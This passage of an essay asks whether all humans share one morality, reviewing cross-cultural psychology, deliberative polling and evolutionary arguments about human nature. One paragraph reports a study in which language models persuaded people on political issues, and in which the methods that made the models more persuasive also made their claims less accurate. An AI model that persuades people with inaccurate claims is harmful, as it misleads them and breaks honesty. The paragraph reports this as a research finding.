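Researchers can define moral rules by how people treat them rather than by what the rules are about. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test of this kind in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, he told children about a wrong act, such as pushing a child off a swing, and asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another country. Turiel classified the judgment as moral if the child answered yes to both, and as conventional if the child thought permission or a change of place would make the act acceptable, as with wearing pyjamas to school.

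Most children draw this distinction by age four, and researchers have found the same pattern in people of several nationalities and religions. The questions don't mention harm, so we could use them to identify a people's moral rules and then see what those rules prohibit.

Turiel also defined moral judgments as those about justice, rights and welfare. If he was right, people should give moral answers only about acts they think harmful or unjust. The anthropologist Richard Shweder tested this with Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and with Americans in Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Indians also condemned a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, and their answers suggested that they saw this as a moral matter. The Americans saw nothing wrong with what the son did.

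Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indians believed the meal would deprive the father's soul of salvation, so they did think someone was harmed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt therefore invented stories with no obvious victim, including one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it, and asked participants whether anyone was hurt. People in the Brazilian city of Recife were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral violations, but social class made a bigger difference than the city. Haidt's questions differed from Turiel's, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions closer to Turiel's and found that participants gave moral answers about several acts they called harmless.

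A defender of the harm definition can also widen "harm". Shaun Nichols found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it, and concluded that disgust can produce moral answers without harm. When other researchers repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone was negatively affected, 71 per cent said that the other guests were. If upsetting onlookers counts as harm, very few condemned acts will be harmless, and it is hard to see what could refute the definition.

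Turiel's own research produced a counterexample. In 1991, he and two colleagues asked American students about incest. Many judged that it would be wrong in any country and whatever the law said, which made their judgments moral by the test, but they appealed to custom or to what is natural, not to harm or rights. Turiel and his colleagues chose not to call these judgments moral because they thought it more precise to reserve the word for clearer cases. The definition therefore survived only because they stipulated it, although Turiel had co-authored a chapter ten years earlier stating that the meaning of "morality" is "something discovered, not stipulated".

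Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, questioned the other half of the prediction, that harmful acts always produce moral answers. They noticed that researchers had used only the kinds of harm that children commit in schoolyards, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In an online study of 1,635 adults, they used examples such as whipping and slavery. In one pair of stories, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. One story is set 300 years ago, when almost everyone approved of such punishment, and the other is set on an American cargo ship in 2004. For each story, participants said whether the act was OK and how bad it was. Other stories varied whether someone in authority had permitted the harm.

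According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results departed quite dramatically from the expected pattern, and a 2015 study by Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and others had similar results. Critics have challenged the methods and analyses of both studies, and the encyclopedia treats the matter as open. If the results hold up, Turiel's test excludes too much from morality. Someone who condemns a flogging today but excuses one three centuries ago is judging by time and place, so the judgment would count as conventional under the test, even though flogging a man is more serious than a breach of etiquette.

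### Whether every society has a morality

Perhaps nobody has found a reliable test because "moral" doesn't name a natural category. Curry and colleagues quote the philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, who wrote in 2010 that researchers had not shown that norms fitting a rich description of moral norms exist in many cultures. Machery has since argued that dividing norms into moral and non-moral ones is a historical invention. He accepts that every society has norms but doubts that all humans set some of them apart as moral. Similarly, all societies have music, but not all distinguish classical from popular.

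In 1957, the philosopher John Ladd described Navajo rules that he found largely egoistic, in that they told people how to look after their own interests. Whether the Navajo he described had a morality may depend on whether the definition of morality allows such rules. If it doesn't, they may have had no morality, and then not all humans share one. If it does, they had a morality, but its basis differed greatly from that of a code that demands self-sacrifice.

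Machery's argument counts against the claim that a universal moral faculty underlies a common code. It counts less strongly against the unity claim as we restated it without moral words, because people can want everyone to follow certain rules without calling those rules moral.

The 60-society study is in a similar position because its coders accepted so many kinds of approval. A society without a separate category of moral rules could still call cowardice shameful. But Bloom asked why cooperation should count as morally good, rather than good in the way that ice cream is. Accepting a wider range of approving words makes the result weaker evidence about morality in particular.

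### Birds on strings

Even if we agree on which rules to compare, a difference between two societies may come from different beliefs about the facts. A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain after both sides had the facts right and reasoned without error or bias. Under the per-person definition, one fundamental disagreement between humans would refute the claim that all humans share one morality.

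Richard Brandt, who had criticized Firth's ideal observers, studied the morality of the Hopi of Arizona in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds and tied them to strings as playthings. The play was rough, and the birds seldom lived long, but adults didn't object. Looking for a belief that would explain this, Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that animals feel no pain, or that they are rewarded for their suffering in an afterlife. He found that they believed neither. He tentatively concluded that the Hopi and many white Americans had a basic difference in attitude towards the suffering of animals.

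Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), objected that fieldwork can't establish that a moral disagreement is fundamental. An observer would have to show that both sides understand the act in the same way in every respect that matters to them. A people's view of birds, for example, may depend on religious ideas that an outsider doesn't know to ask about. She also doubted that a few informants can speak for a whole culture, since its members argue among themselves and may never have examined a practice they tolerate.

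She is right that Brandt couldn't prove his case, but his failure to find an explanation is still evidence. Suppose we start out 80 per cent confident that some factual belief explains the difference, and think that a careful observer would discover such a belief 70 per cent of the time. If he finds none, our confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.55.

More searches by people who know the language and the religion would lower it further. Moody-Adams's standard would also cause problems for claims of fundamental moral agreement, because if we can't know that two peoples understand an act in the same way, we can't establish that they agree about it either.

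A greater weakness in Brandt's case is that the Hopi he met were not idealized judges. They knew that the birds suffered, but they may not have vividly imagined the suffering or heard the arguments against causing it. The same is true of Americans who eat battery-farmed eggs. Brandt's evidence makes a lasting disagreement more likely, but it doesn't show how a long discussion between the two sides would end.

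The Hopi are also among the 60 societies in Curry and colleagues' study. None of the study's seven categories covers cruelty to animals, so the difference that troubled Brandt could not have counted against its prediction.

### Charity to strangers

Some philosophers think we can know without fieldwork that all people agree about a great deal. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could interpret a stranger's language with no dictionary. If a friend sees a ketch, a type of two-masted boat, and says, "Look at that handsome yawl," he may have mistaken one type of boat for another. But if he has a clear view and says this every time, he probably uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We choose the second interpretation because it makes his beliefs mostly true. Davidson called this the principle of charity and thought we have no alternative to it, because if we interpret someone as wrong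 about nearly everything, we have no reason to think we have understood him.

The argument also applies to values, as Davidson came to hold. Suppose an early visitor translated a people's word "blick" as "good", but they say it when someone poisons a well or abandons a baby, and never when someone feeds a guest. We would conclude that the visitor was wrong and that "blick" means something more like "bad". An ethnography could therefore never document a society that disagreed with us about everything moral, because any evidence of such a society would be better evidence of a bad translation.

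The principle of charity limits disagreement, but the claim that all humans share one morality needs far more than that. Charity applies to a person's beliefs as a whole. If a stranger agrees with us about rain, bread and boats, we already have a good start on his language, and we can then understand him when he says something shocking about slaves. Many philosophers also prefer a weaker principle, on which we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires that we can explain in their circumstances, even if we don't share them. We can then understand a Roman slave-owner without agreeing with him about slavery at all.

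Even if every pair of societies agreed extensively about morality, there might be no moral view that all of them shared. Suppose ten societies answer 100 moral questions. The first society rejects the majority's answer to questions 1 to 10, the second to questions 11 to 20, and so on. Any two societies agree on 80 of the 100 questions, which is plenty for translation. But one society dissents on each question, so there is no question on which all ten agree. And the principle of charity concerns what people believe now, so we can't use it to infer what any of these societies would think after idealization.

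Charity also affects how we should read the ethnographic record. Ethnographers who learn a language in the field work out which word means "good" partly by noticing that people use it to describe brave sons and honest neighbours. A coder who later reads in English that these people call bravery good learns something about them, but part of that finding follows from how the word was translated. To find out how much, researchers would have to check what else people used the original words for.

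## Experiments across societies, and after information and discussion

Experimenters study people as they are, but the unity claim is about idealized people. Whether Anna and Victor agree about revenge today doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because learning more could end their agreement or their disagreement. Nobody can fully idealize a person in a laboratory, so every experimental result needs a further argument before it counts for or against the claim.

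One way to supply that argument is to look for what keeps an actual disagreement going. If one side has its facts wrong, idealization would correct the error, and the disagreement would probably disappear. If researchers look for such causes and find none, they have some reason to think the disagreement would survive idealization. Researchers can also give people a little of what idealization would give them, such as accurate figures or a weekend of discussion with opponents, and see whether their views move closer together.

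### Explaining a disagreement away

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias described how to look for such causes in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). They were arguing against moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively correct answers that careful inquiry can discover. Many realists expect inquiry to produce agreement, so they have to explain why it so often hasn't. Doris and Plakias call these explanations "defusing" because they make the disagreement harmless to realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris helped to write, examines the most common ones.

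Suppose two villages disagree about killing a murderer's brother. They may disagree about the facts, such as whether these killings prevent murders or lead to more of them. They may have different background beliefs about, for example, whether the victim's ghost will haunt his family until someone avenges him. One village may be partial because it has more fighters and usually wins feuds. We could check this by asking whether its people would accept the same rule if they were the weaker side. Or one village may be reasoning badly. According to the encyclopedia, calling people irrational requires evidence of an impairment apart from the disputed attitude, and evidence that the impairment helps produce that attitude.

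Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, adds that some apparent disagreements come from applying the same principle in different circumstances. Two societies may both hold that killing is permissible only in extreme need, but differ on infanticide because only one has winters in which a family can't feed another baby.

If none of these explanations fits a disagreement, it is probably fundamental, so idealization wouldn't end it. We can never be certain, because somebody may think of another explanation. But nearly every prominent realist appeals to ignorance of non-moral facts, and Smyth (2021) argues that this will almost always fail to explain the kind of diversity that should worry realists.

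A fundamental disagreement is a bigger problem for the unity claim than for realism. As Fitzpatrick points out, a realist can say that some moral questions are too hard for us or have no definite answer, and some realists don't expect agreement at all. These replies don't help the unity claim on the per-person definition, because a single fundamental disagreement is enough to refute it.

### An insult in a corridor

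Doris and Plakias relied heavily on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on cultures of honor. In such a culture, a man who lets an insult pass shows that others can push him around, so he must answer it, with violence if necessary. Nisbett and Cohen think these cultures tend to develop among herders, because animals are easy to steal and there are often no police nearby. Many settlers of the American South came from herding regions on the fringes of Britain. Nisbett and Cohen argue that the code survived in the South after most of the herds had gone.

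*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reported three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the South and some from the North. As some of the students walked down a narrow corridor, an accomplice of the experimenters bumped into each of them and called him an "asshole". The others walked down the same corridor without being insulted.

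In the first experiment, with 83 participants, observers judged that 85 per cent of the insulted southerners were at least as angry as they were amused, compared with 35 per cent of the insulted northerners. The students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man at a party tries to kiss someone else's fiancée. The second experiment had 173 participants, and the researchers measured hormones in their saliva before and after the walk.

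| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, with 148 participants, a very large man walked straight towards each student where only one of them could pass. Southerners who hadn't been insulted gave way when he was about 2.7 metres away, while insulted southerners gave way at 0.9 metres. The insult made little difference to northerners.

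The insult affected only some of the responses measured. Insulted southerners didn't write more violence into a story about an ambulance or volunteer for stronger electric shocks. The students came from well-off families, and the southerners had chosen to study in the North, so Cohen and colleagues thought a more typical sample would have shown a larger difference.

But these experiments mostly measured feelings and behaviour, and a man can be furious and still think he ought to walk away. Surveys from the same research programme bear more directly on moral judgment. White southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, although southern white men weren't more likely to endorse violence in general.

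Nisbett and Cohen, in *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted that he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the encyclopedia's account of the study, other employers received a letter from an applicant who had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. One southerner told the killer that anyone could have ended up in his situation, and invited him to drop in.

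Suppose southerners and northerners would still want different rules about answering insults after full reflection. The unity claim would then be false on the per-person definition. On the single-standard definition, there would be no morality, and on the overlap definition, morality would include no verdict on violent responses to insults.

According to the encyclopedia, none of the usual ways to explain away the honor findings is convincing. Both groups know the applicant's rival insulted him. An employer in Georgia gains nothing by excusing a stranger from Michigan, so he doesn't seem partial. Nobody has found a cognitive impairment in southerners that would explain their view. The two groups also share a country and a language, so if they can't agree, more distant peoples are unlikely to agree either.

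Fraser and Hauser (2010) replied that the two groups may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of the violence. If one judge gives a killer five years and another gives him eight, they still agree that he did wrong. How much this reply helps depends on how closely standards have to match. Bob and Sally accepted a match to the third decimal place, and by that test a three-year difference in sentence is large.

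A defender of the unity claim can also say that southerners have never vividly pictured the harm their code does. According to the encyclopedia, picturing it might change their minds, but they might also prefer "death before dishonor". To find out, researchers could show people from both regions the homicide figures and let them talk to the families of the dead. They could also introduce them to men whom everyone robbed after they backed down once. If the two groups still wanted different rules a year later, the defender would have to name something else they were missing.

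### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and Plakias's other main example came from unpublished research by Peng and colleagues, which Fitzpatrick describes most fully. American students of European descent and Chinese students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say framing him was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for his punishment.

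The researchers also asked factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering. The two groups gave similar answers. Partiality is an unlikely explanation, because neither group had anything to gain in an imaginary town. But Fitzpatrick reports only which way each group tended to answer, without percentages, so the gap between the groups could be slight or overwhelming.

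The study does little to challenge the claim that humans share basic values. Fitzpatrick notes that both groups seemed to care about the man's freedom and about peace in the town, since the Chinese students blamed someone for what happened to him. But the groups may weigh these values differently. If that difference survives idealization, it would refute the unity claim on the per-person definition, because one standard would condemn the authorities and the other wouldn't.

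A defender could look for a hidden factual disagreement. Perhaps the American students expected the truth to come out and start a worse riot, or thought that officials who frame one man will frame another. Asking the students more questions could settle this.

Fitzpatrick's own, more general reply relies on a model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which children unconsciously pick up the norms of the people around them. These norms then produce quick, emotional verdicts that people often can't explain. Many realists think we discover moral truths by reflective equilibrium, which means looking for principles that fit our considered judgments, then revising either until they all fit together. Most people rarely do this. Fitzpatrick concludes that the students' answers were the raw material of moral inquiry, and that we can't tell from them where that inquiry would lead.

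This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to evidence of agreement. Fitzpatrick mentions research by John Mikhail that found striking similarities between cultures' norms about battery. If quick reactions can't show that idealized people would disagree about framing an innocent man, they can't show that idealized people would agree about battery either.

Researchers could answer the objection by having both groups use the method. The students would write down principles, test them against awkward cases and revise them over several months. If the gap between the groups stayed the same, it would no longer be only a difference in first reactions. Brian Leiter thinks professional philosophers already provide such evidence, since they come closest to ideal conditions for moral inquiry and have continued to disagree.

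### Harm done by accident

Fraser and Hauser thought another finding was a clearer example of moral disagreement than the honor studies. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser had found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, didn't judge harmful actions to be worse than failures to act that did the same harm. Mayan people in a nearby town did, and so did Western internet users. The groups differ in whether they draw this distinction at all, not just in how strongly they draw it.

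Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, studied another distinction that many people assume is universal, between acting on purpose and acting by accident. They asked 322 people in ten societies to judge stories about deliberate and accidental cases of theft, violence, poisoning and eating forbidden food. Eight of the societies were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and two were Western, one urban and one rural.

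People in every society took intentions or circumstances into account, but to very different extents. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the two Western societies gave them more weight than the others did. For certain harms, people in some societies judged a person the same way whether or not he had acted deliberately. Barrett and colleagues suggested that the way people in large industrial societies judge intentions may be a fairly recent cultural norm, not an inherent feature of human moral judgment.

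These results cast doubt on a common candidate for the shared part of morality, the principle that harming someone deliberately is worse than harming them by accident. If some idealized humans would reject this principle for poisoning, the morality shared by all idealized humans would include at most a weaker version with exceptions. The results would also be a problem for describing an ideal judge as someone who pays close attention to motives, because that description may itself express a local norm.

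The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, give a reason to read less into such findings. In Madagascar, people expect catastrophe to follow incest even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that people there understand the difference between deliberate and accidental wrongs very well, even in cases of incest, though their response can look like indifference to intentions. They treat who is to blame and what incest does to society as separate issues. Western drivers do something similar when they accept that a person who misread the sign must still pay the parking fine. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* likewise points out that people everywhere sometimes judge only by what someone did and its consequences.

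Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) studied moral judgment on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where it is good manners not to speculate about what other people are thinking. The islanders judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first got them to think about thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. So part of the difference between Yasawa and the West seems to depend on what people attend to, and idealization might well change that. The change wouldn't necessarily be in the Western direction. Westerners who thought longer about the results of carelessness might move towards the islanders' view.

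To rule out this reply, researchers would need to ask separately who is to blame, who should pay and what the community should do, and make sure that everyone had considered both the act's consequences and the person's state of mind. If some people still blamed the careless as much as the malicious, they would really differ from others about blame.

### Trolleys in 42 countries

The largest of these comparisons found both similarities and differences between countries. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked visitors to a website about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first story, a bystander can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one man. In the second, that track loops back towards the five, so they will survive only if the trolley hits the man and stops.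 In the third, the bystander can save the five only by pushing the man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

On average across countries, 81 per cent accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. People in every country were most willing to accept it in the switch case and least willing in the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues concluded that basic cognitive processes explain this order better than cultural norms do. But the percentages differed substantially between countries.

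The common order counts in favour of a modest version of the unity claim, on which all humans respond to some of the same features of an act, such as whether we use a person's body to save others. It gives much less support to the claim that they reach the same verdicts. If a proportion p of people accept the sacrifice, the probability that two people chosen at random will disagree about it is

2p(1 − p).

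In a country with average figures, two people picked at random have a 31 per cent chance of disagreeing about the switch, 40 per cent about the loop and 50 per cent about the footbridge. Countries can therefore have similar averages even when people within each country often disagree.

Some of this disagreement may be easy to explain away. The participants chose to visit the website and answered questions about an unlikely accident. Some may not have believed that one man's body could stop a trolley. Background beliefs may also differ. *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* suggests that Chinese fatalism could affect people's answers, and someone who thinks fate has already decided who will die may see less reason to intervene.

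Awad and colleagues also found that people were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five in societies where it is hard to find new friends and partners. They suggested that rejecting the sacrifice shows others that you are trustworthy, which matters more when friends and partners are hard to replace. If so, some participants may have been protecting their reputations, which is a form of partiality.

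A stricter study would first check that participants accepted the facts of the story, then ask them in private which rule they wanted every bystander to follow. It would ask again after they had heard the best arguments on both sides. If half of them still rejected the push, the defender could no longer explain their answers by saying that they doubted the story or were worried about their reputations.

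### When people learn the facts

Capital punishment is a useful test of whether facts bring people closer to agreement, because the two sides often argue about whether executions deter murderers. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it the same two studies, one indicating that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The students were more impressed by the study that favoured their own side, and they reported that their views had become more extreme. Later experimenters who measured attitudes directly, instead of asking people how much they had changed, often found no such polarization, but mixed evidence doesn't seem to have brought the two sides closer to agreement either.

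People's views on the death penalty may never have depended on deterrence. Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 people in northern California and found that they knew little about the death penalty. The respondents also said they wouldn't change their minds if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. We would expect this answer from people with a fundamental disagreement, although people are often bad at predicting what would persuade them.

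Longer courses of study do change some minds, but the change may not last. Robert Bohm and colleagues followed students who took a college class on the death penalty. Support for the penalty had fallen by the end of the class, but two or three years later it was back near its original level. The students may have returned to what they really thought once the teacher had gone, or they may equally have forgotten what they had learned and become less idealized again. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out what the students still remembered, and whether those who remembered more had changed back less.

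Correcting a single figure usually does less. In seven experiments, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) gave the correct number to Americans who overestimated how many immigrants live in the United States. The participants revised their estimates but barely changed their attitudes to immigration. A defender can plausibly reply that this number wasn't the fact that mattered, but the reply would be stronger if the defender named the fact that does matter before the next experiment.

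Moral arguments can have larger effects. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,143 students at a Californian university to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Meals with meat also fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the meat group's purchases on campus, with no sign of a rebound in the next few weeks.

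So the discussion persuaded people but left them more divided. By the formula we used for the trolley cases, two students chosen at random would disagree about factory farming 41 per cent of the time in the charity group and 49 per cent of the time in the group that had discussed meat. A minority view has to pass through an even split before it can become unanimous, so this result is as compatible with eventual agreement as with a lasting split in which some people find the argument convincing and others never do. We would need several rounds of argument, from both sides, to see whether people end up agreeing.

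### A weekend of discussion

The American political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they were better informed and had discussed the issue. Organizers draw a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a few days to talk in small groups and question experts. They survey the participants before and after.

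At one such event in 2019, America in One Room, more than 500 voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Fishkin and colleagues found that participants voted differently from a control group about a year later, and traced the difference to greater political engagement. This shows that the weekend had some lasting effect, but not that participants kept the opinions they held at the end of it.

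One event can be unusual, so it helps to look at many. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) measured how each small group's views on each issue changed in 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 cases. They wanted to know whether discussion moves people towards "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones people would have with unlimited information and reflection. This is very close to our notion of idealization. They found only a faint, irregular tendency for the members of a group to become more alike.

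The participants had learned a lot and listened to their opponents, yet on average their views remained almost as spread out as before. If ignorance of each other's arguments were the main cause of moral disagreement, we might have expected their views to converge more. But most of the questions were about public policy rather than basic moral principles, and people are still far from fully informed after a weekend.

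Discussion can also lead people to see a question in the same way, even if they don't give the same answer. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that after deliberative polls, people's rankings of the options more often fitted a single scale, for example from least to most public spending. People whose rankings fit such a scale can favour different points on it, but none of them ranks the middle option last.

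When the members of a group do come to agree, we still have to ask why. Someone may give in because she is outnumbered, or because she likes the others and wants to go home. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, both in Colorado, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Members of each group agreed more after the discussion, even when they gave their opinions anonymously. But the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so people from the two cities disagreed more than before.

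We can see how both things happen at once by splitting the variance, a standard measure of how spread out opinions are, into two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups.

Suppose the average view is 30 on a 100-point scale in one city and 70 in the other, and the variance within each is 400. Each average is 20 points from the overall mean of 50, so the variance between the cities is 20² = 400 and the total variance is 800. After discussion, the variance within each city falls to 100, but the averages move to 20 and 80. The variance between the cities is now 30² = 900, and the total is 1,000. A researcher who visited only one city would report convergence, although the whole population had become more divided.

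Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence of a shared standard. The evidence would be much stronger if many groups with different starting majorities and no contact with each other all reached the same view, and if their members still held it in private months later. Conformity should leave each group near its own starting majority, so convergence across groups would suggest that they had discovered a common standard.

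### Agreement with the help of a machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) replaced the human chairperson with a language model. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the widest predicted support. The members criticized this statement, and the system revised it.

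More than 5,000 people took part in the research. Participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The groups also tended to be less divided about the original question after the process than before. The researchers found a similar pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

This is real movement, but the method picks statements because people will endorse them, and a good compromise can win support without settling the moral question. Anna and Victor might both sign a statement that revenge killings cause terrible suffering and that the courts must take a family's grief seriously. They could still disagree about whether Victor's cousin did wrong when he shot the murderer's brother. To test for a shared standard, researchers would have to ask people in private whether the cousin did wrong, and ask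 them again later.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) gives another reason for caution. In the study, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with language models about 707 political issues. The models changed people's minds, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If a model persuades both Anna and Victor with the same false statistic, they agree more but are further from being idealized. Researchers studying machine-aided agreement therefore need to check the model's claims as well as the participants' opinions.

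### Where the order of arguments matters

All of this assumes that each person would end up with a definite set of values. Yudkowsky conceded that someone who heard the same arguments in a different order might arrive at different values, and Carlsmith has argued that there may be nothing that determines which of these values are really the person's own.

In one area, order makes no difference to an ideal reasoner. If H is a hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, probability theory requires that

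P(H | E₁, then E₂) = P(H | E₂, then E₁).

A detective who learns about the fingerprints before the alibi should end up as confident as one who learns about the alibi first. If people's factual beliefs depend on the order of the evidence, they have made a mistake that idealization would correct.

Moral arguments may not work this way, because they can change what a person cares about, and so how they respond to the next argument. Suppose Bob's concern for animals starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A film about pigs moves him halfway to 100, unless his concern is already below 30, in which case he ignores it. An essay in defence of farming moves him halfway to 0, unless his concern is above 70, in which case he dismisses it as callous. If he sees the film first, he goes to 75 and dismisses the essay. If he reads the essay first, he goes to 25 and ignores the film. Repeating both won't undo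 the effect of the order, because he now ignores one of them.

Experiments show that expertise doesn't stop the order of cases from affecting moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to others. The order of the cases influenced the philosophers' verdicts and which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, order still affected philosophers who were encouraged to reflect before answering. These changes occurred within a single questionnaire and may have faded by the next day, so they don't show that anyone's values would stay different after a lifetime of thought.

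A better experiment would give a large group of people all the main arguments about eating meat, in a random order for each person. Random assignment makes people who hear different orders similar on average, so a lasting difference between their views would have to come from the order. The researchers would then let everyone go through all the arguments again, and ask about their views a year later. If the difference had disappeared, the order had caused only a temporary bias. If it remained, even people who started out alike would have reached different standards by equally good routes.

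That result would mean that "morality" refers to nothing on the single-standard definition. It would also confirm by observation Carlsmith's worry about the per-person definition, that "Bob's standard" may not refer to just one standard. On the overlap definition, we could count only the verdicts that each person would reach by every acceptable route, which would leave fewer verdicts. A defender could restore a single result for each person by ruling that everyone must see the film before the essay, but he would need a reason for that order other than preferring the verdict it leads to.

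## Shared biology and the case of psychopathy

If the order of arguments matters, two people could start out alike and still reach different standards. A defender of the unity claim also needs a reason to think that people start out alike. Yudkowsky's main reason is biological and doesn't depend on how anyone defines "moral".

### Why complex machinery is nearly universal

*On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) sets out the argument in detail, and Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives a short version. The argument concerns complex adaptations. These are organs or mental mechanisms, such as the eye, that have many interdependent parts and evolved to do a particular job. Building one takes hundreds or thousands of genes.

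Sexual reproduction shuffles those genes, because each child receives a random half of each parent's. Yudkowsky imagined an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by one person in ten. The chance that somebody has all six is

0.1⁶ = 1 in 1,000,000.

That lucky person would also be unlikely to pass on the whole set. If she has one copy of each gene and they are inherited separately, each child has only a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of getting all six from her.

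A gene that helps only alongside five rare ones gives its carriers almost no advantage, so natural selection can't make it common. Complex adaptations therefore have to develop one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that depends on A becomes useful and spreads too, then a gene C that depends on both. By the time the adaptation is complex, almost every member of the species has all the genes for it. Two birds of the same species may differ slightly in how smooth their feathers are, but both have wings.

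Yudkowsky applied this to the brain. He wrote that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. He concluded that humans can't come in two kinds with different mental machinery, apart from differences between the sexes.

Tim Tyler, a commenter, correctly objected that B can spread when only 20 per cent of the population has A, provided that B does no harm without it. If B gives a 5 per cent advantage to people with A, its average advantage is 1 per cent, which may be enough. But if B needs five genes, each carried by 20 per cent of people, the average advantage falls to 0.05 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.0016 per cent. The argument is therefore weak for two genes but becomes strong as the number of genes grows.

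Tooby and Cosmides suggested that people with the same design differ so much genetically because of parasites. Germs adapt to the proteins of the body they live in, so it helps to have different proteins from one's neighbours. They compared people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the other two, although the rooms are the same in all three.

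### What can still differ

Humans' shared biological design leaves room for at least four kinds of difference that could matter to morality. The most obvious is a difference of degree. Tooby and Cosmides thought all humans have a mechanism that regulates aggression, but some have a "shorter fuse" because theirs is easier to set off. They compared the effect of genetic variation to 10,000 microscopic lesions scattered at random through each brain.

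A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the same point about pity. Everyone may have the machinery for it, but the amount people feel varies enormously, and some seem to feel none. Suppose Anna and Victor both feel pity for a murderer's brother and anger on behalf of the victim, but Anna feels more pity than anger and Victor the reverse. They have the same emotional machinery, but they may still reach different verdicts on revenge. More information might bring their feelings closer together, but the argument about genes doesn't imply that it will.

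The second difference is sex. Men carry most of the genes for building a uterus, and a gene on the Y chromosome determines which set of instructions the body follows. Complex machinery can therefore differ between men and women without being broken up in each generation. Yudkowsky accepted this exception where natural selection favours different traits in each sex. If the exception extended to the emotions behind moral judgment, it could affect half of humanity.

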